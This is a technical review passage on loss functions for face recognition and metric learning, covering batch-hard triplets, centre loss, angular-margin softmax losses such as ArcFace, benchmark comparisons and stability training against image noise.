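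The other problem is that a change in the network's weights tends to affect similar images in similar ways, so a step that moves the anchor towards the positive can move a nearby negative in the same direction. When Xuan and colleagues trained networks on photographs of birds, cars and hotels using the hardest negatives, most of the resulting triplets moved towards the point where all three embeddings coincide.

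Avoiding hard negatives leaves out the cases that the system gets wrong. Xuan and colleagues suspected that some pairs that happen to start out very close never enter training if the program accepts only semi-hard negatives. When the negative was closer than the positive, they ignored the positive and only pushed the negative away. In a search for photographs of the same hotel, the share of queries with a correct top result rose from 18.8% with semi-hard negatives to 29.2%. The gain was 5.5 percentage points for cars and 1 point for birds.

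### Hard triplets from small batches

Hermans and colleagues showed that hard negatives can also work without such a remedy. They studied person re-identification, which means finding the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras. In 2017, many researchers in that field believed that the triplet loss was worse than training a classifier.

Their method, called batch hard, samples $P$ people and $K$ images of each, for example 18 people with 4 images each, or 72 images. Every image serves as an anchor once. Its positive is the farthest image of the same person in the batch, and its negative is the closest image of anyone else. The loss for each anchor is

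$$\max\Big(0,\; m + \max_{p} D(a,p) - \min_{n} D(a,n)\Big),$$

where $D$ is the ordinary distance, not its square, and embeddings can have any length. The hardest example among 72 random images is usually only moderately hard by the standards of the whole training set. Hermans and colleagues therefore considered the effect similar to FaceNet's moderate choice from a huge batch, at a much lower cost in computing.

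They compared several ways of choosing triplets on 150 people held back from the training set of MARS, a large collection of pedestrian images. The table gives the mean average precision in per cent, which is higher when correct matches appear nearer the top of the search results.

| Triplets used | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.2 | Margin 0.5 | Margin 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.8 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 43.6 |
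| Hard, chosen offline | 16.6 (stuck) | 61.4 | 32.0 (stuck) | 41.5 |
| All in the batch | 59.4 | 60.5 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| All in the batch with nonzero loss | 63.3 | 64.3 | 64.4 | 64.1 |
| Batch hard | 65.1 | 65.3 | 65.1 | 63.8 |

Offline selection sometimes worked well, but it failed badly at two of the four margins and lengthened training from 7 hours to 20. Batch hard gave nearly the same result at every margin. Using all triplets did worse, probably because many had zero loss and diluted the average. Leaving those out recovered most of the difference. The best score, 65.8, came from batch hard with a "soft margin", which replaces $\max(0, z)$ with $\ln(1+e^z)$. This function never reaches zero, so it continues to pull a person's images together after they satisfy the usual margin condition.

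On the test set of Market-1501, another collection of pedestrian images, a network trained with batch hard reached a mean average precision of 69.1%. A similar network that the team trained as a classifier reached 58.1%, even with an extra step of distance learning.

Batch size may explain why the hardest negatives worked for Hermans and colleagues but failed for FaceNet. Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem*, suggest that collapse becomes likely when the batch contains many more images than the embedding has numbers. Both systems used 128 numbers, but FaceNet's batches held thousands of faces and Hermans and colleagues' held 72 or 128 images. The explanation fits those two cases, but Xu and colleagues did not vary the batch size in a controlled experiment, and the systems also differed in other ways that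 could matter. Hermans and colleagues noticed in early trials that squared distances made collapse more likely, though they did not compare squared and unsquared distances side by side.

They also warn against judging progress by the loss. As the network learns to handle some hard cases, batch hard selects others, so the loss can stay flat while the embeddings improve. They recommend tracking the share of triplets with nonzero loss, the lengths of the embeddings and the distances between them. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 can hide a slow collapse, which is one reason they omit this step. Batch hard is still used, for example in *Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Temporal Sequences with Transformer and Hungarian Optimization* (2026), which re-identifies people filmed from above.

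### Do triplets let one person's faces spread out?

Schroff and colleagues preferred triplets to pairs mainly because a loss on pairs pulls all of a person's faces towards a single point. The triplet loss stops pulling once those faces are closer to each other than to anyone else's by at least the margin. A person's faces can then lie along a manifold, a smooth curve or surface in the embedding space. For example, the embeddings might trace out a curve as a head turns from left to right. A positive pair at a squared distance of 0.5 has no triplet loss if every negative lies beyond 0.7, but its contrastive loss is 0.25. Weinberger and colleagues had earlier made the related point that nearest-neighbour classification doesn't need tight clusters.

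The argument is plausible, but Schroff and colleagues acknowledged that they had not compared the losses directly. *Deep metric learning using Triplet network* (Hoffer and Ailon, 2014) had compared them, with a somewhat different triplet loss. A classifier on top of the embeddings reached 99.54% accuracy on MNIST after training with triplets and 97.9% after training with pairs. On three other datasets, Hoffer and Ailon could not get any meaningful result from pairs, so their pair training may simply have been poorly tuned. They suspected a deeper problem with pairs, that whether two images count as "similar" depends on context. Two people are similar among random objects but dissimilar among portraits. A triplet avoids this problem because it only records which of two images is closer to a third.

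Zeng measured the spread within each class as 0.074 with triplets and 0.031 with pairs on artificial data, and as 0.0059 and 0.0030 on MNIST. These results support the argument, but a larger follow-up weakens it. In *Variance & Greediness*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared seven losses on five datasets and concluded that triplets preserve more variation within a class. However, they measured a larger average distance within a class with triplets than with the contrastive loss on only three of the five datasets. The other two, of car models and bird species, resemble face recognition most closely because each has about 200 classes that look much alike. Triplets also pushed classes farther apart on most datasets. As a fraction of the distance between classes, the spread within them was larger with triplets on only one dataset, of clothing. For retrieval, triplets did better on some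 datasets and pairs on others. None of these experiments used faces.

The choice of triplets also affects the spread. In a comparison in *Improved Embeddings with Easy Positive Triplet Mining* (2019), training on all triplets or on the farthest positives produced tight clusters, while training on only the closest positives left the classes much looser. FaceNet used all positive pairs, so each person's embeddings may have been less spread out than the argument suggests.

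*Rethinking preventing class-collapsing in metric learning with margin-based losses* (2020) proves that if some labels are randomly wrong, an embedding that minimises the expected triplet loss maps each class to a single point. This is milder than the collapse of the whole network, because different classes can still have different points. Real training rarely reaches an exact minimum, but large face collections do contain wrong labels.

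### Accuracy and the scale of the data

FaceNet was trained on 100 to 200 million face pictures of about 8 million people, whereas the classifier in DeepFace, a 2014 system, was trained on pictures of just over 4,000 people.

The standard test at the time was Labeled Faces in the Wild, in which a system must decide whether two photographs show the same person. FaceNet was right 99.63% of the time, compared with 99.47% for the previous best system, which cut the error rate by 30%. That result used a separate face detector to crop the photographs. With a simple central crop, accuracy was 98.87%, so better cropping removed about two thirds of the errors. Five of the 13 same-person pairs that FaceNet rejected were mislabelled. On YouTube Faces, which uses pairs of videos, the system averaged the similarity over the first 100 frames with a detected face and reached 95.12%, compared with the previous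 best of 93.2%.

Part of this result may be due to the amount of training data rather than the loss. In one experiment, the team trained a smaller network for 700 hours on collections of different sizes. The validation rate was 76.3% with 2.6 million pictures, 85.1% with 26 million and 86.2% with 260 million. Most of the improvement came from the increase to 26 million.

Results with public data were lower. In *MassFace*, Li (2019) trained a compact network on the public CASIA-WebFace collection and tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Accuracy was 92.2% with the triplet loss alone, 97.1% when the network was trained as an ordinary classifier, and 98.0% when the classifier was then trained further with triplets. Li's network was also much smaller than FaceNet's best, so the data can't account for the whole difference from FaceNet's 99.63%. Still, the results suggest that the triplet loss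 needs either a great deal of data or good initial weights. Li also found that batches of a fixed size worked better with more people and fewer pictures of each.

### The JPEG test

Schroff and colleagues also tested how FaceNet coped with poor images. JPEG compression saves space by storing fine detail less accurately, and a lower quality setting loses more of it. The validation rate changed as follows:

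| JPEG quality | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation rate | 86.5% | 86.1% | 85.5% | 83.9% | 81.4% | 67.3% |

FaceNet's validation rate fell by only about 5 percentage points when JPEG quality dropped from 90 to 20, and the team called the network surprisingly robust to compression. At quality 10, the rate was 19 points lower than at 90. Reducing the size of the pictures had a similar effect. The network had trained on faces of 220 by 220 pixels, and its validation rate was 84.5% at 120 by 120 and 79.5% at 80 by 80, but only 37.8% at 40 by 40.

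The test covered one network and one of five portions of the test data, so differences of a point or less mean little. The large drop at quality 10 and the tolerance of moderate compression are both clear. This tolerance is useful because most photographs online are JPEG files. It may come from FaceNet's training, which required photographs of the same person to have similar embeddings. Those photographs may well have varied in quality, but no experiment isolated this effect.

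The validation rate only measures how well the system separates same-person pairs from different-person pairs, so the results don't show that a picture and its compressed copy have nearly the same embedding. Because the rate is measured at a fixed share of false acceptances and not at a fixed threshold, a shift in all the distances could leave the rate unchanged.

FaceNet's JPEG results also provide little evidence about robustness to adversarial examples. A JPEG encoder applies the same procedure whatever network will later process the picture, whereas an attacker searches for the change that moves a particular network's output the most. Heavy compression can alter many pixels by more than the usual adversarial limit of 8 levels and still do little harm, just as random noise harms a digit classifier far less than a smaller adversarial change does. A direct test would search within a fixed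 limit for the change that moves a face's embedding farthest, then check whether the face still matches its owner. Schroff and colleagues did not run such a test, and their triplets did not train the network to pass one, though other researchers later put adversarial images into triplets for that purpose.

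## Centre loss and its successors in face recognition

Pair and triplet losses compare images with one another, but a network can also learn face embeddings by training as an ordinary classifier of the people in its training set. Developers then discard the final layer, which names the person, and compare the embeddings that fed into it. In *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition* (2016), Wen, Zhang and colleagues proposed improving this approach with a centre loss, which pulls each embedding towards a learned centre for its class. In face recognition, each class is one person.

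### What classification leaves undone

The final layer of a classifier has a weight vector $w_j$ and a constant $b_j$ for each person $j$. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ for the person it shows. The usual classification loss, which face recognition researchers call the softmax loss, is

$$L_S = -\sum_i \log\frac{e^{w_{y_i}^\top u_i + b_{y_i}}}{\sum_j e^{w_j^\top u_i + b_j}} .$$

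This loss is low whenever the correct person's score is well above all the others, even if that person's embeddings are far apart. Suppose each embedding is a single number, and the classifier labels positive numbers as Anna and negative ones as Ben. If Anna's two photographs lie at 1 and 9 and Ben's lies at −1, the classifier gets all three right. But Anna's first photograph is 2 away from Ben's and 8 away from her second, so comparing distances would match it with Ben's.

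Wen and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained a network on MNIST with only two numbers per embedding, so that they could plot the results. The ten digits occupied separate regions, but the embeddings of each digit were widely spread. This spread does little harm in a closed-set test, but a face recognition system used on new people has to rely on distances between embeddings.

Adding a contrastive or triplet loss would tighten the classes, but the number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of images. The 700,000 training images that Wen and colleagues used could form about 245 billion pairs. Centre loss needs only one distance per image and no search for useful pairs.

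### The loss and the moving centres

With $c_j$ for the centre of person $j$, the centre loss over a batch is

$$L_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \|u_i - c_{y_i}\|_2^2 ,$$

and the network trains on the joint loss $L = L_S + \lambda L_C$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull towards the centres. Wen and colleagues used 0.003 in their main experiments and found that accuracy was stable over a wide range of values.

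Ideally, each centre would be the average embedding of all of a person's images. Computing that average after every training step would mean running the whole training set through the network each time, so Wen and colleagues update the centres from the current batch instead. If the batch has $n_j$ images of person $j$, the update is

$$\Delta c_j = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}(c_j-u_i)}{1+n_j}, \qquad c_j \leftarrow c_j - \alpha\,\Delta c_j ,$$

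where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the centres' learning rate. The centres of people who do not appear in the batch stay where they are.

Suppose a batch has two images of one person, with embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$, and the person's centre is at $(0,0)$. The centre loss is $\tfrac12(1^2+3^2)=5$. The sum in the update is $(-4,0)$, and dividing by 3 gives $\Delta c = (-1.33,\,0)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the new centre is about $(0.67,\,0)$, a third of the way from the old centre to the batch average, $(2,0)$. In the same step, the loss pulls both embeddings towards the old centre, the farther one three times as hard.

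If a batch contained one image of a person, that person's centre would move a quarter of the way towards it. These small steps limit how far a single mislabelled photograph can move a centre.

Centre loss cannot be used alone, because it pulls embeddings and their centres together but does not keep different people's embeddings apart. The loss is zero if every embedding and every centre is the zero vector, and Wen and colleagues warn that training with centre loss alone leads to this solution. Adding the softmax loss prevents this, because the softmax loss stays high when every image has the same embedding.

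### Softmax, pairs and centres compared

Wen and colleagues trained the same network with three losses. They tested on Labeled Faces in the Wild, YouTube Faces and MegaFace, a benchmark that mixes a correct match with a million pictures of other people. MegaFace's identification rate is the share of searches that rank the right person first. Its verification rate is the share of same-person pairs that a system accepts when its threshold also accepts one in a million pairs of different people. For MegaFace, the team cut the training set to 490,000 images to meet the rules for small training sets.

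| Training loss | Labeled Faces in the Wild | YouTube Faces | MegaFace identification | MegaFace verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.37% | 91.1% | 41.9% | 41.3% |
| Softmax + contrastive | 99.10% | 93.8% | 57.2% | 70.0% |
| Softmax + centre | 99.28% | 94.9% | 65.2% | 76.5% |

Adding either contrastive loss or centre loss to softmax improved greatly on softmax alone. On the 6,000 test pairs of Labeled Faces in the Wild, the network with contrastive loss made about 54 errors and the one with centre loss about 43, a difference too small to mean much. Centre loss's 8-point lead in MegaFace identification is more convincing. It also trained faster, taking 14 hours compared with 22 for contrastive loss.

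A later comparison casts doubt on the 8-point gap. When Liu and colleagues tested their SphereFace loss in 2017, they also trained the older losses on a single 64-layer network and chose the weights of the contrastive and centre terms by cross-validation. MegaFace identification was 54.9% with softmax, 65.2% with softmax and contrastive loss, 64.8% with triplets and 65.5% with softmax and centre loss. The result for centre loss had hardly changed since 2016, but contrastive loss now nearly matched it. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from the network or the settings. Centre loss did save effort, since it matched the other two without any selection of pairs or triplets.

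All of these MegaFace figures are also too low. In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) checked the benchmark by hand and found many wrong labels. Correcting the labels raised the identification rate of one of their networks from 77.5% to 91.75%.

### Does centre loss keep people apart?

Centre loss measures only the distance from an embedding to its own centre, so separating different people depends on the softmax loss. *Contrastive-Center Loss for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) argues that this is not enough, because centres move little during training and those that start close together tend to stay close.

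Deng and colleagues later measured a related effect with an angular version of centre loss, which penalises the angle between an embedding and its person's weight vector. Adding this penalty to a softmax loss on fixed-length embeddings reduced the average angle between a training image and its person's average embedding from 50.5° to 17.5°. But the average angle between one person and the nearest other person also fell, from 59.2° to 24.1°, so most of the tightening came from everyone moving closer together. The spread within a person still shrank slightly more than the gap between people (65% compared with 59%), and accuracy rose on all three of the team's tests.

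The contrastive-centre loss replaces each squared distance with a ratio:

$$L_{CC} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\|u_i-c_{y_i}\|_2^2}{\sum_{j\neq y_i}\|u_i-c_j\|_2^2 + 1} .$$

The network can lower this loss by moving an embedding closer to its own centre or farther from the other centres. On MNIST, the centres lay about 50 from their common midpoint, compared with 10 to 15 for ordinary centre loss. These distances alone are weak evidence that the classes are better separated, because doubling every distance hardly changes the ratio and the paper does not report the spread within each class. Accuracy rose from 98.94% to 99.17% on MNIST and from 92.1% to 92.45% on CIFAR-10. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, it rose from 98.55% to 98.68%, or about eight more correct pairs out of 6,000.

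The form of the ratio may explain why the gain on faces was so small. Suppose an embedding is at a squared distance of 4 from every centre but its own, and one of those other centres then moves to a squared distance of 1. With ten classes, the denominator falls from 37 to 34, a change of 8%. With 10,000 people, it falls from 39,997 to 39,994. A single lookalike therefore hardly changes the loss, although lookalikes cause most of the difficulty in face recognition.

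### From a point to a region

Centre loss also pushes all of a person's photographs towards the same embedding. In *A Comprehensive Study on Center Loss for Deep Face Recognition*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) conceded that this constraint is too strong, because pose, age, lighting and obstructions make one face look very different from picture to picture. Schroff and colleagues had made a similar argument for triplets.

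The 2019 version replaces the point with a ball of radius $\rho$ around the centre. If an embedding lies at distance $d$ from the centre, its loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max(0,\; d-\rho)\big)^2 .$$

Embeddings inside the ball have no loss, and the loss pulls those outside only as far as the ball's surface. In the earlier example, the two embeddings are 1 and 3 from the centre. With a radius of 1, the nearer one has no loss and the farther one has a loss of 2, so the total falls from 5 to 2.

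Wen and colleagues tested several radii on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Accuracy on the usual 6,000 pairs hardly changed, from 99.30% with a radius of 0 to 99.35% with a radius of 25. They also ran a harder search test on the same photographs, in which a system has to rank the right person first while accepting only 1% of strangers. Softmax alone scored 63.9%, and the original centre loss, which uses a single point as the target for each person, scored only slightly higher at 64.7%. A radius of 25 raised the score to 79.3% and doubled the average distance from an embedding to its centre.

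The radius may not account for all of the improvement, because a larger radius also weakens the overall pull towards the centre. With a better choice of $\lambda$ and no radius, the original loss reached 73.1%, achieving more than half of the same improvement.

Another change in the 2019 study helped more. Wen and colleagues noticed that a person's centre $c_j$ and the classifier's weight vector $w_j$ for that person end up pointing in similar directions, so they dropped the separate centres and used $c_j = \gamma w_j$, with a single learned number $\gamma$ for everybody. In the search test, the best score rose from 73.1% to 83.6%, even though the network had fewer numbers to learn. SphereFace, which has no separate centres either, scored 91.3% on the same test.

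### Angular margins

If the classifier's weight vectors can serve as centres, a margin can go directly into the softmax loss, with no second loss term to balance against it. Liu and colleagues gave another reason for this approach, arguing that a margin in angle suits a softmax classifier better than one in straight-line distance because the classifier tends to arrange its embeddings by direction. Most face systems also compare embeddings by angle.

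The first step is to remove the constants $b_j$ and scale every weight vector and embedding to length 1. The score for person $j$ is then $\cos\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the embedding and that person's weight vector. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, which is too small a range for a softmax over many people. If an embedding matched the correct person's weight vector exactly and was at right angles to 9,999 others, the correct person would get a probability of only about 0.03%. The loss therefore multiplies every cosine by a constant $s$, often 64.

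The second step is to make the correct person's score worse than it really is. Deng and colleagues wrote the three best-known versions as one formula. For an image of person $y$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(\cos(m_1\theta_y+m_2)-m_3)}}{e^{s(\cos(m_1\theta_y+m_2)-m_3)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}} .$$

SphereFace multiplies the angle by $m_1$, ArcFace adds $m_2$ to the angle, and CosFace subtracts $m_3$ from the cosine. With $m_1=1$ and $m_2=m_3=0$, there is no margin. The margin applies only in training, and the deployed system compares embeddings by their plain cosine.

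For example, suppose a face is 40° from its own weight vector and 60° from the only other one. The table uses $s=64$ and the margins that worked best for Deng and colleagues. An $m_2$ of 0.5 radians is about 28.6°.

| Loss | Margin | Correct person's cosine after the margin | Loss for this face | Angle below which the correct person scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 0.77 | almost 0 | 60° |
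| SphereFace | $m_1=1.35$ | 0.59 | 0.004 | 44.4° |
| CosFace | $m_3=0.35$ | 0.42 | 5.4 | 31.8° |
| ArcFace | $m_2=0.5$ | 0.36 | 8.7 | 31.4° |

The cosine between the face's embedding and the other person's weight vector is 0.5. Without a margin, the face is already classified correctly, so training would not move its embedding. With CosFace or ArcFace, the loss stays high until the embedding is less than about 32° from its own person's weight vector. This applies to every image of that person, so their embeddings gather around the weight vector.

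Liu and colleagues originally used $m_1=4$ and did not fix the length of the embeddings. They chose 4 by asking when the widest angle within one person would be smaller than the narrowest angle between two people. With two weight vectors separated by an angle $\phi$, the embeddings that satisfy the margin for one person span at most

$$\frac{\phi}{m_1-1}+\frac{\phi}{m_1+1},$$

and the gap between the two people is at least $\phi(m_1-1)/(m_1+1)$. The gap is at least as large as the span if $m_1 \ge 2+\sqrt3 \approx 3.73$. If the weight vectors are 90° apart, an $m_1$ of 3 allows a span of 67.5° and a gap of 45°, while an $m_1$ of 4 gives 48° and 54°. This guarantee covers only training images that satisfy the margin, not new people.

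The experiments suggest that the margin was responsible for the improvement. Accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild was 97.88% with ordinary softmax and 97.90% with weight vectors of fixed length but no margin. It rose to 98.40%, 99.25% and 99.42% with $m_1$ set to 2, 3 and 4.

SphereFace's large multiplier made training unstable, so Liu and colleagues had to mix in the ordinary softmax loss at first. CosFace and ArcFace avoid this problem. Deng and colleagues found that SphereFace trained without trouble at a smaller multiplier, $m_1=1.35$. They compared the losses using one type of network and the CASIA-WebFace training set. CFP-FP tests matching between frontal and profile faces, and AgeDB-30 tests matching between pictures taken at different ages.

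| Loss | Labeled Faces in the Wild | CFP-FP | AgeDB-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 99.08% | 94.39% | 92.33% |
| Softmax, fixed lengths, no margin | 98.56% | 89.79% | 88.72% |
| The same, with a pull towards the centre | 98.75% | 93.81% | 90.92% |
| Triplet | 98.98% | 91.90% | 89.98% |
| SphereFace | 99.11% | 94.38% | 91.70% |
| CosFace | 99.51% | 95.44% | 94.56% |
| ArcFace | 99.53% | 95.56% | 95.15% |
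| ArcFace, with a pull towards the centre | 99.45% | 95.37% | 94.73% |

Once the loss had an angular margin, a separate pull towards the centre no longer helped, probably because ArcFace already turns each person's weight vector into a centre. The angle between a person's weight vector and the mean of that person's embeddings averaged 14° with ArcFace and 44° without a margin.

### What face recognition systems train with now

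Margin-based softmax losses are now the standard choice in published work. *FunFace* (2026) lists SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace as the three most widely used losses with a fixed margin, and *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026) calls this family standard practice. ArcFace remains the usual open baseline, according to *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026). *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025) notes that it is also common in competition entries.

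CosFace and ArcFace perform almost equally well. *ExpFace* (2025) retrained both under the same conditions and tested them on six benchmarks. With either of two large training sets, their scores never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points, and neither was consistently ahead. The choice can matter more for small networks. In *FaceLiVTv2* (2026), which describes a network for mobile phones, CosFace scored 97.47% on CFP-FP and ArcFace 96.63%.

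Many newer losses adjust the margin from image to image. AdaFace sets the margin according to the length of the embedding before scaling, which it uses as a rough measure of image quality. ElasticFace draws the margin at random from a normal distribution. *Sparsity-Inducing Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2026) points out that all of these methods still alter the scores and then apply the standard softmax loss.

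At least one leading system still uses a moving centre. LVFace, from ByteDance, took first place in March 2025 in a long-running competition on recognising masked faces. *LVFace* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training, all based on CosFace. The first compares each face with a random tenth of the other people in the training set. The second adds another CosFace term, which measures angles to a running average of each person's embeddings instead of to the weight vectors. The third extends the comparison to all the other people. You, Li and colleagues added the running average because unusual photographs of a person can skew the weight vector. Wen and colleagues slowed the updates to their centres for a similar reason in 2016.

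Face recognition has become very accurate under good conditions. In *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, Kim, Jain and Liu (2025) cite a NIST test in which the best systems failed to find the right person in only 0.13% of searches through 12.4 million people. They credit larger datasets and better networks as well as better losses.

### How much did new losses help?

Data, networks and losses all improved together, so a higher score in a new paper does not show that its loss is better. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) examined this problem in the wider field of metric learning in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, using photographs of birds, cars and products. Papers in that field often reported improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss.

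Musgrave and colleagues found several reasons to doubt those figures:

- **Different networks.** One widely cited paper used a ResNet-50 while its competitors used GoogleNet. Before any training on the car photographs, the nearest neighbour was correct for 43.5% of cars with the first network and 33.9% with the second.
- **Tuning on the test set.** Most papers had no separate validation data, and reported the best test score seen during training.
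- **Weak baselines.** Many papers copied low scores for the older losses, some of which seem to come from a 2016 implementation. For a batch of 32 images, it used 16 pairs out of a possible 496. It also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is usually about 0.1.

They then compared 13 losses, one of them also with a special method of choosing pairs, all on the same pretrained network. They used half of the classes in each dataset for training and validation, and the other half for testing. For each loss, they ran an automatic search over 50 combinations of settings and scored each combination by four-fold cross-validation, which trains on three quarters of the training classes and validates on the rest, in rotation. Finally, they trained ten times with the best settings and averaged the results.

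They also used a stricter measure of accuracy. If a picture has ten matches in the collection, its score depends on its ten nearest neighbours, and correct ones count for more if they come earlier. A system that gets only the first neighbour right scores 10%, but would score 100% on the usual measure. The table shows the results for embeddings of 512 numbers, made by joining the outputs of the four networks from cross-validation.

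| Loss | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained network) | 14.2% | 5.9% | 23.4% |
| Contrastive (2006) | 26.5% | 24.9% | 44.4% |
| Triplet (2006) | 23.7% | 23.0% | 43.4% |
| Softmax with fixed-length weights (2017) | 25.3% | 26.0% | 47.1% |
| CosFace (2018) | 26.7% | 27.6% | 46.9% |
| ArcFace (2019) | 26.5% | 27.2% | 47.4% |

The contrastive loss from 2006 matched ArcFace on birds and came within about three points of it on cars and products. Musgrave and colleagues concluded that real progress had been marginal at best. To check whether small batches had distorted the comparison, they repeated the bird experiment with 256 images per batch instead of 32. Only FastAP improved much, and it then performed about as well as the other losses.

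The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) goes slightly too far in saying that well-tuned methods perform almost the same. CosFace and ArcFace beat the contrastive loss on cars and products by several times the margins of error. But ArcFace's lead on cars disappears with the individual networks' 128-number embeddings.

Musgrave and colleagues included CosFace and ArcFace because earlier papers on learned distances had ignored them, but they did not test centre loss or use face images. Their conclusion may not fully apply to face recognition, where training sets contain thousands of people or more. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, SphereFace reached 72.7% on MegaFace, 7 points more than the contrastive, triplet and centre losses on the same network. That gap is larger than any between the contrastive loss and the newer losses in the table above, although they were testing their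 own loss.

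## Stability training and the change in what counts as a similar pair

In face recognition, two photographs form a positive pair because they show the same person. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, applied the same kind of loss to a picture and a slightly noisy copy of it. This change of pair affects what the network learns to ignore and how training prevents collapse. Self-supervised learning, which trains networks without labels, uses positive pairs somewhere between these two kinds, often two random crops or recolourings of one picture.

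### Three kinds of positive pair

| Positive pair | Where it comes from | Labels | What the network may discard | What prevents collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs of one person | A collection sorted by person | Needed for every photograph | Pose, lighting, expression, age, background | Other people's photographs, as negatives or as rival classes |
| Two crops or recolourings of one picture | A program that alters the picture at random | None | Position, scale, exact colour | Negatives, stop-gradient with a predictor, clustering, or a penalty on correlated numbers |
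| One picture with and without slight noise | A program that adds the noise | None for the pair itself | Only the noise | The loss for the network's main task, or a term that ties it to its earlier outputs |

A face recognition network has to discard a lot of information, such as whether the person is smiling. Training a network to match cropped or recoloured copies of an image also teaches it to discard real information, as training on shifted digits did in 2006. For example, a network that has learned to ignore colour may confuse a yellow flower with a white one of the same shape. A slightly noisy copy shows the same scene in the same place and in nearly the same colours, so a network can ignore the noise without losing anything a viewer would notice.

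However, a network learns little about what a picture shows from noisy copies, because it could match a picture with its copy using almost any detail, such as the average colour of each corner. Stability training therefore adds these pairs to the training of a network that is already learning another task.

### The stability loss

Zheng and colleagues at Google wanted to find near-duplicates in large collections of web images, such as a photograph and a compressed copy of it. A threshold on the distance between embeddings usually works. But even with no attacker involved, saving a picture at JPEG quality 50 sometimes moved its embedding by about the distance between two unrelated pictures. Classifiers were also unstable under ordinary changes. A network gave the class "fox" a score of 27% in one video frame and 63% in a neighbouring frame that looked identical.

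Their remedy adds a second term to the training loss:

$$L = L_0(x) + \alpha\,D\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big), \qquad x' = x+\eta, \quad \eta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss for the ordinary task, $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are, and $\alpha$ weights the stability term. The program draws new Gaussian noise $\eta_k$ for every pixel at every training step.

For image search, $L_0$ is a triplet loss on a query $q$, a positive $p$ and a negative $n$, with margin $g$. The outputs are embeddings of 64 numbers, scaled to length 1, and $D$ is the ordinary distance between them. Each of the three images gets its own noisy copy:

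$$L = \max\big(0,\; g + \|f(q)-f(p)\|_2 - \|f(q)-f(n)\|_2\big) + \alpha\sum_{x\in\{q,p,n\}}\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2 .$$

Unlike the triplet term, the stability term has no margin, so it penalises any distance between the embeddings of a picture and its noisy copy.

For classification, $L_0$ is the usual loss on the correct class $y$, and the stability term compares the probabilities that the network gives to each class $j$:

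$$L = -\log P(y\,|\,x) \;-\; \alpha\sum_j P(j\,|\,x)\,\log P(j\,|\,x').$$

The formula for this term is a cross-entropy, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as a KL divergence. The cross-entropy is generally larger than the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives them 90% and 10% on the clean image but 60% and 40% on the noisy one. The cross-entropy is then 0.55. If the noisy prediction also became 90% and 10%, it would still be 0.33, and the network could lower it further only by becoming more confident about both images. The term therefore rewards confidence as well as stability, though only slightly when $\alpha$ is small.

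The main task prevents collapse in both versions, because a network that gave every image the same output could neither rank images nor classify them.

To save computing time, the team first trained the network on the ordinary task alone, then added the stability term and adjusted only the final, fully connected layers. In their experiments, this worked as well as training the whole network on both terms from the start.

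### Why the task loss leaves out the noisy copies

A simpler way to make a network tolerate noise is data augmentation, which treats noisy copies as ordinary training examples. Zheng and colleagues tried this for image search and found that it made the results much worse. They tested it on about 14,000 hand-labelled triplets. The score is the number of triplets in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, counting only those with an image among the 30 results closest to the query. It fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 with noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and to 5,065 with $\sigma = 0.2$.

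Zheng and colleagues attribute the fall to underfitting, meaning that the network no longer learns its task well. A plausible reason is that strong noise hides fine details, such as the weave of a fabric, that separate a close match from a looser one. A network trained to rank noisy images correctly must rely on coarser features, even when the images are clean. In stability training, the ranking loss depends only on clean images, and $\alpha$ limits how much accuracy the network loses in exchange for stability.

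The team successfully used noise of $\sigma = 0.2$ in this way, with $\alpha = 0.1$. They did not report a run of data augmentation that gave the noisy copies a similarly small weight, so some of the advantage may come from the small weight rather than from keeping the noisy copies out of the task loss.

### Results on compressed and resized images

To test near-duplicate detection, the team paired 650,000 images from Google Image Search with altered copies. With JPEG copies at quality 50, 76% of pairs lay within a distance of 0.1 before stability training and 86% afterwards. The team also used 900,000 pairs of different images, each pair from the results of a single search, because shorter distances could simply mean that all the embeddings had moved closer together. At a threshold where 98% of the reported duplicates were real, stability training raised the share of JPEG duplicates found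 by 3 percentage points.

The next table gives the search scores and the share of ImageNet pictures for which the network's first answer was correct.

| Test images | Search score, ordinary | Search score, stabilised | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, stabilised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,312 | 7,368 | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| JPEG quality 50 | 7,286 | 7,360 | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| JPEG quality 10 | – | – | 61.1% | 67.9% |
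| Thumbnails | 7,160 | 7,172 | – | – |
| Slight crops | 7,298 | 7,322 | – | – |

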